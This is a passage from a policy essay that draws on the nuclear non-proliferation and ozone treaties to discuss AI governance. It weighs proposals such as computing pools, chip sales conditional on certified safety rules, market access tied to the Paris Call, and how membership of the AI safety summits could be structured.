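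About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in its first fifty years only North Korea announced that it was leaving. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. Defections may be rare partly because many members never wanted a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that membership made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

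Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the bargain. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but the nuclear powers are modernising those that remain. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons also have a complaint about peaceful nuclear technology. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. In 2008 the group gave India an exemption, although India had never signed the treaty. Countries that had signed could reasonably ask what they had gained by signing.

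India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Researchers disagree about how typical this is. Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons. These programmes give a country useful skills, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful.

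### When the benefit spreads the danger

AI chips are more like reactors than CFC-free fridges, because the same chips can run software that reads a hospital's X-rays or agents that hack into its systems. Suppose the aid worth 3 in the example consists of chips that add ten percentage points to the chance of disaster, even when all eight states hold back. Every state, including the one that receives the chips, then has an additional expected loss of 2. The recipient would now lose 21 in all by joining, so it refuses again. The others would have to offer aid worth more than 4, which they could easily do unless the extra chips added still more danger.

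Sharing some benefits carries much less risk than sharing others. Sharing warnings about incidents adds almost no risk. Giving access to a model on its developer's servers adds little, because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Sharing chips is riskier, and sharing the weights of a dangerous model is riskiest, because nobody can recall the copies. Developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models and made no specific promise about how to address that danger while doing so.

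The features that make a benefit safe for the giver often make it less attractive to the receiver. For example, a government that fears dependence on foreign companies wants models and machines that nobody abroad can switch off.

### Proposals that link access to safety

Several governments now pursue both aims. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport ministry said the main message from Bridgetown was that AI should be human-centred and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. The minister, Lulu Ranne, also said the summit had heeded the Call for Control. But the current proposals differ in how much they would require in return for access.

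| Proposal | What countries or companies would get | What they would promise | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional computing pools | A basic level of computing power | Nothing specified so far | Low for small, supervised pools |
| Regional testing capacity | Money, skills and tools to test AI | Nothing specified so far | Low |
| Chip sales conditional on safety rules | Advanced chips | National rules that an international agency has certified | High if a buyer evades the rules |
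| Market access conditional on the Paris Call | Permission to sell AI | Acceptance of its principles | None directly |
| Joint frontier models | A share in a new leading model | Whatever the partners agree | High, because it adds a frontier developer |

Participants in Bridgetown wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to provide the computing pools together, Xinhua reported. The pools resemble the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, but nobody proposed obligations for recipients in return. Most recipients have no frontier developer to restrain, but they could still agree to report incidents and to refuse to host models that other members consider too dangerous. A pool would also be easier to supervise than the same chips scattered among many owners, since one operator could see who was using them. However, Mia Mottley wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI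 on its own terms, and a foreign supervisor would limit that freedom. A committee with equal representation, like the Multilateral Fund's, might make supervision more acceptable.

The first money is probably best spent on testing capacity. In UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, António Guterres argued that "safety travels with the technology" if governments use the same tests and risk measures and agree on who answers for failures. Testing needn't be expensive if neighbouring countries share the work. South-East Asian governments set up an AI safety network in 2025 under Malaysia's leadership. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned in New Delhi that standards would stay on paper without agencies to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same session, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank described exercises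 with large technology companies in which countries with few specialists could learn to defend themselves against AI attacks.

But funding testing capacity gives donors little leverage. Rich countries want poorer ones to find and report faults, so a threat to withdraw the money would hardly be credible. The same is true of a threat to withhold warnings about incidents. Donors should probably provide both without conditions and seek leverage elsewhere.

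In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes that only countries with certified rules for frontier AI be allowed to import advanced chips. An international agency would certify those rules, promote research and share AI's benefits. The scheme would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chip suppliers could therefore turn away a country more effectively than reactor suppliers can.

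That advantage may not last if China's own chips improve, because a country that could buy good chips from either side would have little reason to accept one side's conditions. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous computing power, and says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that. The scheme could also draw the same complaint as the nuclear treaty. If Washington restricted chips to hold back a rival while claiming to act for safety, or sold them to a friendly government that ignored the rules, other countries would soon stop believing in the exchange.

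Macron's idea of making market access depend on the Paris Call's principles is the closest thing to the ozone trade bans. It needs no new technology, and companies would find it hard to give up customers in Europe and Japan. But the ozone treaty couldn't take effect until its members accounted for two thirds of consumption. A similar rule for AI computing power would require the United States to join, since it had about three quarters of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues catalogued in 2025. The signatories would also be shutting out products that their own hospitals and businesses use. And since the principles are vague, a company could accept them and change very little.

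*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a more ambitious plan in which European and other "bridge powers" would pool their computing power to build their own frontier models. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but keeping up with the leaders would probably take far more investment. Success would give these countries something to bargain with, but it would also increase the number of powers that have to restrain themselves. In the version of the example where nobody knows how many must hold back, fear alone can keep four states in an agreement but not six, because with six, each state's restraint lowers its expected loss by only 3.3 and requires giving up 4. A consortium that acted together would count as one state, which is a reason to prefer it to several national projects.

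### Who should attend the summits

Velasco and colleagues compare four ways to decide who attends the AI summits. The host can choose, which is quick but makes the guest list unpredictable. A fixed club can admit countries that meet agreed criteria, which helps its members focus but looks elitist to everyone else. A permanent core can invite guests, who may resent their lesser status. Finally, every country can attend, which gives the meeting legitimacy but makes a strong text less likely.

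One proposal is to split the talks into two tracks. A core group would negotiate on the most advanced AI, with the leading companies as members or observers, and governments would focus on that track when they wanted a political declaration. A wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. The Bletchley and Seoul summits already worked a little like this, since all the delegations met on one day and a smaller group of leaders met separately.

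The proposed core of 15 countries and the EU includes the United States, China and India, but no country from Africa or Latin America. Kenya is left out even though it belongs to the international network of safety institutes. The core would also choose the hosts and set the agenda on advanced AI. Poorer countries would get a place to discuss benefits but almost no say over limits, which is uncomfortably close to the division that many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty resent. A fairer arrangement could follow the ozone treaty, with a small group drafting the limits, any country able to join later, and newcomers sharing control of the money.

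The organisers of a core group would have to choose between willing members and powerful ones. A core that includes the United States covers most frontier developers, but it may agree on less than the Nordic leaders did without the United States. The Bridgetown organisers avoided the choice by planning no negotiated text and leaving out military uses of AI. They expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

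Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 is small enough to negotiate a text, and it includes both leading AI powers, South Africa and the African Union. But it works by consensus, so British officials will need either a text Washington already likes or an offer that makes joining worthwhile, as with China and India in 1990.
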